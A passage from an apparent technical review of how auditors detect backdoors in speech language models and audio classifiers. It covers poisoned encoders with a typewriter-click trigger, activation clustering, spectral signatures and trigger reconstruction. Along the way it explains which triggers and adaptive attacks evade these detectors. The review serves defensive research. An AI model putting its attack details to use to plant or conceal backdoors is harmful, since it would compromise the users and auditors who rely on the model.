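In a model without a backdoor, the click made almost no difference. In the poisoned encoders, the average cosine similarity fell to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other three tasks. After the connector, which had been trained on clean data, it returned almost to 1 for transcription, gender and age, but only to 0.93 for emotion. This matches the attack success rates, since emotion was also the only task on which the backdoor still worked when the poisoned encoder was reused.

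Fortier and colleagues hypothesize that clean training erases a backdoor when the payload plainly contradicts the correct answer, which would explain why emotion is different. The malicious sentence contradicts almost any true transcript, and "female" contradicts a recording of a man. Emotion is more ambiguous, and a recording labelled "fear" might plausibly sound angry, so the payload can be compatible with the correct answer.

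One problem with this hypothesis is that the clean training data contained no added clicks, so the new connector never received a triggered recording with its correct label. Alternatively, the poisoned encoder may have shifted its representations of triggered recordings towards those of genuinely angry ones. A new connector would learn from clean data to pass on anger, so it would also pass on the false anger. But this doesn't explain why the gender backdoor failed, because an encoder could also shift men's voices towards women's. Comparing the direction of the shift with the difference between angry and calm recordings would help test this explanation.

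They also argue that the shift is larger in transcription because a malicious transcript has to override the whole recording, while a label requires a smaller change. But the number of clicks could also explain the difference, since the transcription recordings contained many and the others only one. An encoder that has learned to respond to clicks would presumably respond more to nine than to one. Measuring the shift for emotion recognition with repeated clicks would separate the two explanations.

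An embedding can contain a trace of the click even when its similarity to the original embedding is close to 1. Suppose the click adds a small vector at right angles to the original, one tenth as long. The similarity is then 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. If the click always adds the same vector, later components can learn to respond to it. Something like this probably happened when Fortier and colleagues kept the encoder clean. The click barely changed the encoder's output, but the connector and language model still learned the backdoor with 91.0% success.

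### Where should an auditor look first?

For an added sound like the click, the encoder's output is the best place to start. The encoder can carry the backdoor alone, and the shift was larger at its output than after the retrained connector. Consistent with this, Krčo and colleagues activated a payload by patching a single late encoder layer from one backdoored Whisper model into another. But a clean encoder doesn't rule out a backdoor elsewhere in the system, so the connector should come next, and then the language model's adapters.

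Comparing weights with a trusted public version can narrow the search further without any triggered recordings. In the typewriter model, the nine frozen encoder layers are identical to those in the public WavLM, so the attacker can't have hidden anything in them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison exposes any unauthorised change to a public encoder. It is conclusive if the supplier says the encoder is unchanged, but if the supplier fine-tuned it for legitimate reasons, many weights will differ anyway.

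Yang and colleagues look for a backdoor among legitimate weight changes, although they tested their method only on models that take images. They subtract the connector's public weights from the suspect ones and use a matrix decomposition to find the main directions in which training changed the weights. They then fine-tune the public connector for a few steps on a small set of clean examples and find the main directions of that change too. In the image model LLaVA-1.5, most directions from the backdoored and clean training were within 30 degrees of each other. But for each of six attacks, one direction in the backdoored connector was more than 70 degrees from any in the clean one. Removing such directions cut the attack success rate to about zero, so the backdoors depended on them.

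The method is attractive for speech because it never uses the trigger. However, it needs a public starting point, and speech connectors often have none because they are trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues report that the method also works when the attacker trains the image encoder, so the fine-tuned layers of WavLM might be a better place to try it. A direction could also stand out because the supplier trained the model for a different purpose from the auditor's clean examples. An auditor would need to know how often that happens before treating such a direction as evidence of an attack.

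An auditor who checks only the connector's output could miss a poisoned encoder. In the reused transcription system, the click moved the encoder's output by 52 degrees but hardly moved the connector's output. The system was safe against this trigger, but the backdoor might work again if another developer combined the same encoder with a different connector or trained on data that the attacker had also poisoned. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) deliberately planted dormant backdoors in image encoders, which became active when the victim fine-tuned the released encoder on clean data.

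The main practical problem with measuring the shift is that it requires the trigger. Fortier and colleagues had the click, so they could compare the same recording with and without it. This comparison cancels out differences between speakers and sentences, which otherwise dominate the embeddings. Their standard clustering test had no such pairs and failed to isolate the poisoned recordings. An auditor without the trigger could lay a few thousand candidate sounds over clean speech and look for any that move the suspect encoder's output much more than the public encoder's. The click would stand out because it had almost no effect on the clean model. Nobody knows how closely a candidate would have to match the trigger, or whether the sound of a different typewriter would work.

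### One pipeline and one click

Fortier and colleagues also attacked all four tasks with three other encoders, and attack success rates ranged from 51.8% for age with wav2vec 2.0 to 99.4% for emotion with Whisper. But they did the component analysis only with WavLM and TinyLlama, and reported a single figure for each set-up, with no error bars. They chose this pipeline because its parts are easy to separate and exchange. In a larger model whose developers have trained all the parts together for longer, the backdoor might be distributed differently.

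They also used only one trigger, an audible click that has little to do with speech. The advice to start with the encoder may not hold for the speed and emotion triggers that Lin and colleagues planted in larger models, or when the trigger is a particular person's voice. A clean encoder barely responds to the click, which may be why poisoning the language model alone did so little. But it responds strongly to many properties of a voice, as Glazer and colleagues showed when they predicted speakers' gender from Whisper's activations. The language model would already receive what it needed to recognise a trigger of that kind, so the attacker might not need to change the encoder, and the backdoor could be entirely in the language model's adapters.

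## Can poisoned recordings be found by clustering activations?

An auditor who has a poisoned model's training set but doesn't know the trigger has plenty of triggered recordings, but they are unmarked and mixed in with the clean ones. The two best-known methods for separating the two kinds date from 2018. Their inventors tested both methods on images and one of them on film reviews as well.

### Activation clustering

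Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons. In one of their tests, the attacker pastes a picture of a post-it note onto stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network recognises a real speed limit sign by its usual features, but it puts a poisoned image in the same class because it detects a stop sign with a note on it. The activations for the two should therefore differ.

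The method has five steps:

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the model computes its answer.
3. Take all the examples with one label and reduce their activations to ten numbers each, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently.
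4. Split the examples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that the squared distances from the examples to their nearest centres are as small as possible.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned, and move on to the next label.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means splits a class into two groups whether or not it contains poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging the groups. The quickest is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned examples formed a group about as large as their share of the class. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each example is to its own group than to the other one. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable test was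 to retrain the model without the suspicious group and let the new model label it. The new model mostly gives legitimate examples their old label, but it tends to label poisoned stop signs as stop signs again.

The clustering required no trusted data. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, it put 99.97% of images in the right group. Clustering the raw pixels got only 58.6% right, so poisoned and clean images differed much more clearly in the network's activations than in their pixels. Accuracy was 100% for both the traffic signs and the film reviews, where the trigger was the made-up name "travelerthehorse" at the end of a review.

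Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would make the method less accurate. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the clustering was still 99.9% accurate. They suspect this is because the network never had to learn to tell a 7 from an 8 once both had the same label. If they are right, the method may work less well on speech language models. A model that has to report a speaker's words, gender and emotion must distinguish an angry man from an angry woman, even if both are labelled "angry".

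### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let *r*ᵢ be the activations of example *i*, and *r̄* the average over all examples with the same label. After subtracting the average from every example, they find *v*, the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most (the top singular direction). The score is the squared projection onto it:

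τᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)²

If the poisoned examples are far from the genuine ones, the data is spread out along the line between the two groups, and *v* points roughly along that line. The average lies close to the larger group, so the poisoned minority gets the high scores. The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, then removes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains.

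Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the score works. Suppose a share *ε* of the class is poisoned, with *ε* below one half, and neither the poisoned nor the clean examples have a variance above *σ*² in any direction. The scores then separate the two groups reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*. At 5% poison, that is a large distance, about 11*σ*. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

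They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, using triggers of one or a few coloured pixels. With 250 or 500 poisoned images, one round of removal usually left only a few, although one run left 57 of 250. After retraining, the triggers worked about as rarely as they did on a network trained without poisoned images. Like Chen and colleagues, they also tested a mixed class, which combined cats and dogs as "pets", and the method removed every poisoned image from it.

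The method can fail when there is less poison. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) added 125 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class. The backdoor worked 63% of the time, and removing the images with the highest scores didn't get rid of it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives the single-pixel trigger as a case where poisoned and clean activations separate poorly. Hayase and colleagues attribute such failures to *v* pointing the wrong way, which happens when the clean examples vary more along some other direction than along the one that separates the poison.

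### Four tasks, and a split by gender

Fortier and colleagues applied activation clustering to their typewriter-click models. For the emotion backdoor, they used all the training recordings labelled "angry", both genuine and poisoned, and for the gender backdoor, all those labelled "female". Transcription and age have no fixed classes, so they chose the recordings another way. For transcription they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones, and for age they used speakers between 18 and 32, a range centred on the payload of 25. They took the embeddings from the encoder's output, where they expected the backdoor to be strongest. They reduced each embedding to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and ran k-means on the results.

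Sorting the activations into two clusters did not isolate the poisoned recordings on any of the four tasks. On three of them, the clusters separated male speakers from female speakers instead. In the age task, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned, so an auditor who deleted it would have lost nearly two clean recordings for every poisoned one removed.

The gender task was a surprising exception. Its poisoned recordings were of men labelled "female", so a split by gender would have found them, but the clusters did not divide that way. Perhaps training the encoder on these labels moved these men's embeddings in among the women's. If so, training the backdoor also hid the poisoned recordings in the suspect model's embeddings. The unmodified public WavLM would probably still separate the men from the women.

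With four clusters, the poisoned recordings ended up together in one cluster on every task. This is encouraging because it means the activations contain information that helps distinguish poisoned recordings from clean ones. But Fortier and colleagues chose four clusters by trial and error, and they knew which recordings were poisoned. An auditor who didn't know would have no reason to stop at four, and would still have to work out which cluster contained the poisoned recordings.

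The emotion task shows how hard it could be to tell poisoned recordings from ordinary ones that cluster together. In one of its four clusters, 84% of the recordings were of the same sentence, "It's eleven o'clock", which 72 actors had read in an angry voice. Two other clusters followed gender. To an auditor looking for recordings that share an unusual sound, the eleven o'clock cluster looks just like poison. It might well be the smallest cluster too, since the actors read twelve sentences. Fortier and colleagues warn that comparing cluster sizes and silhouette scores becomes unstable as the number of clusters grows. The retraining test should work better, but it requires training a new speech language model for each suspicious cluster. It would also be noisy for emotion, where even the unpoisoned model made many mistakes.

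Listening might be the best test here. Chen and colleagues suggest showing a person a summary of each cluster, such as the average of its images. The speech equivalent is to play ten recordings from each cluster, and anybody would notice the sound of a typewriter. This only helps with audible triggers, and for one this loud, playing ten random recordings from the "angry" class would probably be enough without clustering.

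### How far must the poison stand out?

A short calculation helps to explain why gender wins. It is an illustration with idealised groups and does not come from Fortier and colleagues.

K-means looks for the split that leaves the least variance within the groups, which is also the one that removes the most. Suppose a class consists of two compact groups, one with a share *p* of the examples, and the distance between their centres is *d*. The overall average lies on the line between the centres, (1 − *p*)*d* from the first and *pd* from the second. Separating the two groups therefore removes a variance of

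*p*(1 − *p*)²*d*² + (1 − *p*)*p*²*d*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

If half the speakers are women, splitting the recordings by gender reduces the variance within clusters by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the squared distance between the average activations for women and men. If 10% of the recordings are poisoned, separating them from the clean ones reduces it by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the squared distance between the poisoned and clean averages. Separating the poisoned recordings reduces the variance more only if the poisoned and clean averages are more than √(0.25/0.09) ≈ 1.67 times as far apart as the gender averages.

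| Poisoned share of the class | Poison distance needed, relative to gender distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 27% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.67 |
| 4.8% | 2.35 |
| 1% | 5.03 |

The 4.8% row is the transcription test, which had 500 poisoned recordings among 10,500. The 27% row roughly matches the emotion test. Fortier and colleagues poisoned 7.5% of the recordings that were not already angry, so if the six emotions are equally common, poisoned recordings make up about 27% of everything labelled "angry". At that share, the click only had to move the embeddings slightly further than gender does for clustering to separate the poisoned recordings, but the clusters still split by gender. Having too few poisoned recordings may explain why clustering failed on transcription, but it can't be the main reason it failed on emotion.

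Real voices don't form compact groups, so these ratios are only a guide. Recordings also differ in the speaker's age and accent and in the sentence spoken, and k-means can reduce the variance within clusters by splitting on any of these instead of on whether a recording is poisoned.

The same calculation applies to spectral signatures. In the proof by Tran and colleagues, poison adds a variance of *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² along the line between the two averages, which is the same expression with *ε* in place of *p*. If gender adds more variance than the poison does, *v* points from men to women. Men and women then get similar squared scores, since both are about equally far from the average, and the most extreme voices get the highest scores. Fortier and colleagues did not test spectral signatures, but on their embeddings the method would probably have removed very deep and very high voices.

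### Would a later layer work better?

Fortier and colleagues may have had trouble partly because they took the activations from the output of a speech encoder, which is far from the last layer. That output has to contain whatever information any task might need, including the speaker's gender and age and every word spoken. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer, and found on the handwritten digits that adding earlier layers made detection worse.

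Gender should matter much less when the language model is about to write "angry". An auditor could ask the model only about emotion, record the language model's activations just before it answers, and cluster those. This would be closer to the original method and to its assumption that the model makes little use of differences within a class. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Neural Networks*, Belluomini (2022) offers some support, finding that neurons in a network's last layer vary unusually strongly when the input contains the trigger. Most of his experiments used image classifiers, but he also analysed the activations of a speech-command model with an echo as its trigger.

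The later layers might also be worse. If the poisoned encoder represents a recording with a click in nearly the same way as a genuinely angry one, the layers after it will process both alike, and clustering their activations won't separate the two. Clustering at several points in the same model would settle this with little compute, since the recordings only have to go through the model once.

### Tests on spoken commands

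A speech-command classifier has only one task, so it should suit these methods better. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the Speech Commands dataset in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*. They divided the data into ten command words, background noise and a large class of other words. They laid a quiet clap over the start of 5,407 recordings from the other-words class and changed their labels to "left". They then filtered the training data in various ways and retrained the classifier on what remained.

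| Filter | Poisoned recordings removed | Clean recordings removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random 30% | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.5% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| Label-free clustering | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Label-free clustering, two rounds | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |

Activation clustering did worse than deleting recordings at random, which removes poisoned and clean ones at the same rate. The test was hardly fair, though, because both older methods rely on poisoned recordings being a minority. The training set contains only 3,577 genuine recordings of "left", so about 60% of that class was poisoned. Even if clustering had separated the two kinds perfectly, an auditor who flagged the smaller group would have flagged the genuine recordings. Thebaud and colleagues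 note that both methods have worked with smaller proportions of poison. They also suggest that a quiet sound laid over speech is harder to separate than a patch that replaces part of an image.

Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings but were still ineffective, because about 1,600 remained. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen are enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply. A filter therefore has to remove almost all of the poisoned recordings to be useful.

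Their own method is the label-free clustering in the table. They trained a separate network on the same recordings without labels, so nothing in its training linked a clap to "left". A recording of "cat" with a quiet clap should then stay close to other recordings of "cat". They grouped the recordings into 1,000 clusters and kept only those with the most common label in their cluster. The second round repeats the clustering after a projection that separates the remaining classes.

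The method worked nearly as well against a whistle as against the clap, and it worked wherever in the recording the clap came. When the trigger was a dog's bark, it removed 97.6% of the poisoned recordings, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time with those that remained. When the clap was five times as loud, the method removed only 0.02%. Presumably the loud claps sounded so alike that these recordings formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. Thebaud and colleagues think the older methods still partly work against louder triggers, so it may make sense to run both kinds.

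The majority vote seems unlikely to work for emotion in a speech language model, because label-free embeddings tend to group recordings by speaker or sentence. In Fortier and colleagues' emotion data, such a cluster would contain all six labels, and the vote would discard most of the recordings.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes another detector based on activation statistics and extends it from images to the Speech Commands dataset, with a twentieth of a second of noise as the trigger. The model is again a single-task classifier, so the experiment doesn't test whether the detector works on embeddings that also represent gender and words.

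### Removing the differences that are already known

If differences in gender and sentence obscure the poisoned recordings, an auditor could remove those differences before clustering. This would mean subtracting from each embedding the average for all recordings of the same sentence by speakers of the same gender. The emotion recordings come with both labels. Where labels are missing, the suspect model can often predict them, because a backdoor in one task is supposed to leave the others working.

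In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) use a similar but more thorough method for images. They treat each example's activations as the sum of a part that depends on its class and a part for everything else, such as lighting or facial expression. They assume the second part varies the same way in every class, and estimate that variation from a small set of clean examples. For each class, they then test whether one group or a mixture of two describes the activations better, measuring distances relative to the normal variation. A gap between men and women would have little effect on this measure, because the same gap exists in every class.

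The method found the poisoned class in sets of traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. It needed little clean data (0.3% of the traffic sign set was enough). Tang and colleagues did not test it on speech, but spoken commands seem to fit its assumption well, since all kinds of people say "left" and "right". The emotion recordings seem to fit too, because the same actors read the same sentences in every emotion. The method flags a class whose score is far from the median of all the classes' scores, which is harder to judge with six emotions than with 43 kinds of traffic sign. With two genders it can't work at all, since both scores are equally far from their median. Nor can it be used for free transcription, which has no classes to compare.

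Clustering separately within each speaker or sentence is simpler and needs no such assumption. All the recordings in a group then share that attribute, so it can't cause the split. But the groups get small. If 72 actors read "It's eleven o'clock" angrily, also splitting by gender leaves a few dozen speakers in each group, with only a handful of poisoned recordings if the attacker poisoned few. The method also fails if the trigger is the attribute that defines the groups, as with a backdoor triggered by one person's voice.

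Hayase and colleagues address this problem with a method that needs no labels for gender or anything else. They estimate the average and spread of the clean activations with robust statistics, which a small share of poisoned examples can't distort much. They then whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean part varies equally in every direction. This makes poison stand out if it lies in a direction where clean examples hardly vary. On CIFAR-10, the method removed the backdoor completely in the range where plain spectral signatures had failed.

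Whitening might make clustering much less likely to split recordings by gender. In the idealised calculation, two groups of equal size can be at most two standard deviations apart after whitening, however far apart they were before, because the gap itself makes up most of the variance in that direction. If 10% of recordings were poisoned, a two-way split would then separate them from the clean ones, rather than split by gender, if their centre were more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the clean centre, measured by the spread of clean recordings in that direction. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the gender gap, whereas without whitening it rises with the gap.

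However, this method needs a good estimate of the clean activations' spread. Its guarantee assumes that those activations follow a bell curve, which they don't if different voices produce two separate peaks. Estimating the spread also takes far more examples than dimensions, so Hayase and colleagues first reduce the activations to a small number of directions. They had to develop a procedure for choosing that number, because the method could fail completely when they kept 60 directions. An auditor may find it as awkward to choose this number as to choose the number of clusters.

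Only two of these replies have published speech results cited here. Fortier and colleagues tested using more clusters, and Thebaud and colleagues tested clustering without labels. The evidence for robust statistics and for the method of Tang and colleagues comes from images. Subtracting known attributes and clustering within groups would both be easy to try on the typewriter models, where the right answers are known.

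Combining the two original methods seems less promising. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) does this for medical images and reports only the examples that both methods flag, so it misses any poison that either method misses. To avoid false alarms in clean classes, it also ignores any split in which the smaller group is more than 35% of the class. Under that rule, an auditor working on speech would ignore an even split between men and women and conclude that the class was clean.

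Even a method that accounts for speaker gender may fail against a careful attacker, who can deliberately make poisoned activations harder to separate from clean ones.

### Who has the training data?

Everything above requires the defender to have the poisoned recordings. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that this is realistic when the defender collected the data, perhaps from untrusted contributors, but not when the attacker trained the model and can keep the data. Someone who downloads a finished speech recogniser therefore can't use the method. They could ask the supplier for the training set, but a dishonest supplier would hand over a version without the poisoned recordings.

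People who have the training data can also use simpler checks, and clustering should have to outperform them. A program that counts identical transcripts would find the typewriter model's malicious sentence. Running a trusted recogniser over the training set would expose most other false transcripts, and the public WavLM might expose recordings of men labelled as women. Clustering is more useful where labels are subjective, as with emotion, because an independent model's labels will also differ from many that weren't poisoned.

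A company that runs a model it didn't train could still save users' recordings and cluster those with the same output. The triggered recordings might form a group if an attacker used the trigger often, but neither k-means nor a squared projection is likely to pick out a single triggered recording among perhaps millions.

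## Can the trigger be reconstructed from a speech classifier?

An auditor who downloads a finished model has no training recordings to cluster, but can use the model to search for the trigger. The auditor takes a set of clean recordings and looks for one change that makes the model give the same answer to all of them. If a very small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor, and the change gives an idea of what activates it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind and tested it on image classifiers.

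### The smallest change that works

Making a clean classifier label every recording "left" normally takes a large change to the audio. In the extreme case, each recording would have to be replaced with somebody saying "left". But if a model has a backdoor, and adding a short beep makes it output "left" whatever the speaker said, then the smallest change that works for "left" can't be larger than the beep. Attackers prefer small triggers because they are harder to notice, so the target label should need a much smaller change than the others.

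Neural Cleanse describes a change by a mask *m* and a pattern *d*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*d*

Here *x* is a clean input, and *m* and *d* stay the same for every input. Each entry of the mask is between 0 and 1. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the input, where it is 0, the input stays as it was, and in between the two are mixed. For each label *y*, the method uses gradients to find the mask and pattern that minimise

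loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + *λ*|*m*|

over the clean inputs. The loss is low when the model's output *f*(*x*′) is the label *y*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's entries, so the second term penalises large changes. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two. Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that the change still turns more than 99% of the inputs into *y*.

The search produces one mask per label, and the last step is to check whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier of ten spoken commands gives masks of size 52, 48, 50, 55, 47, 51, 49, 53, 46 and 12. The median is 49.5. The distances from the median range from 0.5 to 37.5, and their own median, known as the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is therefore

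37.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 10.1

The threshold is 2, so the method flags the tenth command as the target of a backdoor. It would flag any command whose mask is smaller than about 42. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the tenth command's mask would score only 2.9, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

A threshold of 2 is fairly low for judging a whole model. If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a bell curve, about one in 44 would be small enough to cross it by chance, so a clean model with ten commands would have roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm. In the image experiments, however, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. The method did also flag 23 clean labels in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 people.

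Four of the six models were trained on poisoned data, with a small white square as the trigger. The reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one, usually with a few pixels missing. For the other two models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image and six to eleven times smaller than the original, but it still activated the backdoor more than 97.5% of the time.

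Even an inaccurate reconstruction can help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed triggers to some clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on them for one pass. The real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. Training on clean images alone left it above 93% in the four models backdoored through poisoned training data.

### When does the comparison between labels fail?

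Large triggers are harder to detect because the change required to produce the target label is then nearly as large as for any other label. Neural Cleanse could detect square triggers covering up to 18% of a handwritten digit image and 39% of a face image. The limit was higher for faces because a change that makes the model classify 1,282 other people as one person has to be large.

A model with several target labels can also escape detection. Suppose five of the ten commands have backdoors, with mask sizes of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the other five have mask sizes of 47, 48, 50, 52 and 55. The median is 30.5 and every mask size is about equally far from it, so the smallest mask has an anomaly index of only 0.7. In the experiments, detection worked with up to three of ten digits infected, but became very difficult with more than eight of 43 traffic signs infected. The search still found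 the right triggers, so an auditor who looked at the masks instead of relying on the index would notice them.

With only two labels, such as male and female, the test cannot flag either one, because the two masks are equally far from their median, so both always have an index of 0.67.

The search also assumes that one trigger sends every input to the same label. Xu and colleagues point out that the search fails when the trigger shifts each label to the next one, so that "yes" becomes "no" and "no" becomes "up". The room-echo backdoor described earlier also violates the assumption, because it works only on recordings from one class. The auditor can instead search each pair of source and target labels separately, which takes 90 searches rather than ten for a model with ten commands. This worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on one backdoor in a digit classifier.

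### From pixels to sound

There is some direct evidence that the method works on speech. Xu and colleagues reimplemented Neural Cleanse for their classifiers of ten spoken commands. It reached an AUC of 91.2% for triggers that replaced 0.05 to 0.2 seconds of a one-second recording with noise, and 96.7% for triggers that mixed noise into the whole recording at a strength of 5% to 20%.

Both kinds of trigger fit the mask-and-pattern form exactly. They need masks of the same size, since a mask of 1 over a tenth of the recording has the same sum as a mask of 0.1 over all of it. For a given model, the noise came at the same moment in every poisoned recording. The result is therefore good evidence about fixed sounds at fixed times, but it provides little evidence about the more natural triggers in recent attacks.

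An auditor repeating the search on another speech model first has to choose between the waveform and the spectrogram, which affects how large a trigger appears. In Koffas and colleagues' ultrasonic attack, the tone could last for the whole one-second recording. It would then fill the waveform but perhaps only one of 40 frequency bands in the spectrogram, or 2.5%. A 220-millisecond typewriter click spreads across most frequencies, so it would occupy about 22% of a one-second recording in either form, which is more than Neural Cleanse could handle on the digits.

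The size of the mask is also a doubtful measure for sound. Pixels have a fixed range, and most images use much of it. Speech often uses only a small part of the range that a recording allows. If the speech peaks at a tenth of the maximum and the pattern reaches the maximum, a mask of 0.1 everywhere adds a sound as loud as the speaker. It may be better to drop the mask and search for an added sound *δ*, minimising

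loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *λ*‖*δ*‖²

The last term is the sound's energy, so the auditor would compare how loud a sound must be to produce each label. The outlier test could stay the same.

A search over the spectrogram can produce patterns that no real sound would, because spectrograms usually use overlapping slices of time. If each slice is 25 milliseconds long and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, neighbouring slices share 60% of their measurements, so they can't vary independently. A gradient search that treats every cell as independent might find tiny impossible patterns for all ten commands, including the clean ones, and the real trigger would no longer stand out. The auditor could check for this by turning the pattern back into a waveform, computing its spectrogram again and testing whether the model still gives the same answer. Searching over the waveform instead, with the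 spectrogram calculation included in the gradients, avoids the problem.

### Triggers that move, and front ends that block gradients

An image trigger is usually in a fixed corner, but an audio trigger can come at any time. Krčo and colleagues mention an attack whose triggers last less than a second and imitate birdsong or footsteps, and Huang and colleagues list it as one that works at any position. This should make the search easier. A trigger that works at any position also works at the start of the recording, so a search that tries only the start can find it.

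Reconstruction is harder if the trigger has to come at a particular point in the speech. One of the attacks in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* inserts a high-pitched signal where the recording is loudest, so its position differs from one recording to the next. If the model has learned to respond only there, no single fixed position will work for as many as 99% of recordings. The auditor could use gradients to adjust a short sound while inserting it at the loudest point of each recording, or at a random point each time. This would also suit recordings of different lengths, for which a mask of fixed size makes little sense.

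The software that prepares audio for the network can also make the gradient search harder. The usual steps of a spectrogram calculation have usable gradients, but some other steps don't. Rounding to whole numbers has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a voice activity detector that deletes quiet passages switches abruptly between keeping and deleting them. Sometimes the front end is a separate program that provides no gradients. An auditor who has the code can rewrite or approximate these steps for the search, then test the resulting sound on the original system. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate the gradients by running the model on altered recordings. Changing one audio sample at a time in a one-second recording at 16 kHz would take 16,000 runs for a single step of the search, although estimates from random changes need fewer.

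### Which triggers fit a mask and a pattern?

A fixed pattern can represent a tone or a click well, because the same sound works for every speaker. It represents a spoken word less well, and it can't represent a change of speed, which alters every recording differently. A fixed pattern could imitate fast speech only by overwriting the recording with a fast one. That takes as large a mask as overwriting it with a genuine example of the target label. Since the same can be done for every other label, the target wouldn't stand out.

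The same goes for pitch, emotion and voice. For these the auditor would have to replace the mask and pattern with a transformation *T*, whose settings *θ* are the same for all recordings:

loss(*f*(*T*_θ(*x*)), *y*) + *λ*·size(*θ*)

If the trigger is a change in speed or pitch, the auditor can try a range of values without computing gradients and count how many recordings receive each label at each value. A clean model would make more mistakes as the distortion grew, while a backdoored one would give the target label unusually often. Clean models can also favour one label when the sound is distorted enough, so it would help to run the same test on a trusted model of the same design.

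Results from *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* suggest that such a search would have found its pitch-based attack. The attack raises the pitch of the whole recording by five semitones to hide an inserted signal, and the two together succeed 95.8% of the time on one ten-command classifier. Raising the pitch without the signal still succeeded 65.0% of the time. An auditor who tried different pitch shifts without knowing about the signal would therefore see the classifier label most recordings "left" at five semitones.

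Such a search can miss a change that is small or that it doesn't quite match. The same researchers trained other models with a pitch change as the only trigger. Depending on the model, a change of one semitone triggered the backdoor in 5% to 38% of recordings, and a change of five semitones in 73% to 86%. Weak backdoors might be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes, but they are also less useful to an attacker.

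For emotion and voice triggers, *T* would be a voice converter. Many converters take a list of numbers that describes the desired voice, and the search could use gradients to adjust those numbers while keeping the words the same. The auditor could then listen to the resulting voice. However, Huang and colleagues' attack changes the voice only in a short section of each recording, so a search that converts the entire recording might miss it.

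### Searching without knowing the transformation

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to learn the transformation. They had noticed that a small group of activations in a late layer of a backdoored image classifier takes almost the same values whenever the image contains the trigger, whatever else is in it. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for the transformation and this group of activations at the same time.

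The search lets the transformation change each image only slightly. It also requires the chosen activations to be nearly the same for all transformed images and, by default, to make up at most 5% of the layer. FeatureRE then runs clean images through the model with only those activations set to the values it found, and flags the model if more than 80% of the images switch to the target label. It doesn't compare labels with each other, so it avoids the problem that the outlier test has when many labels are infected.

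FeatureRE correctly identified whether a model was backdoored or clean 93% of the time on average. In one test on classifiers of small photographs, the trigger was a colour filter, which changes the entire picture. FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones, while four older reconstruction methods caught between 0 and 13 of the backdoored models. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, FeatureRE again caught 18 of 20, and the older methods caught between 3 and 11. Ten clean images per class were enough for FeatureRE to work.

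An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can make it much less accurate. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored models to entangle the trigger's activations with the others, and detection accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. This also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary backdoored model.

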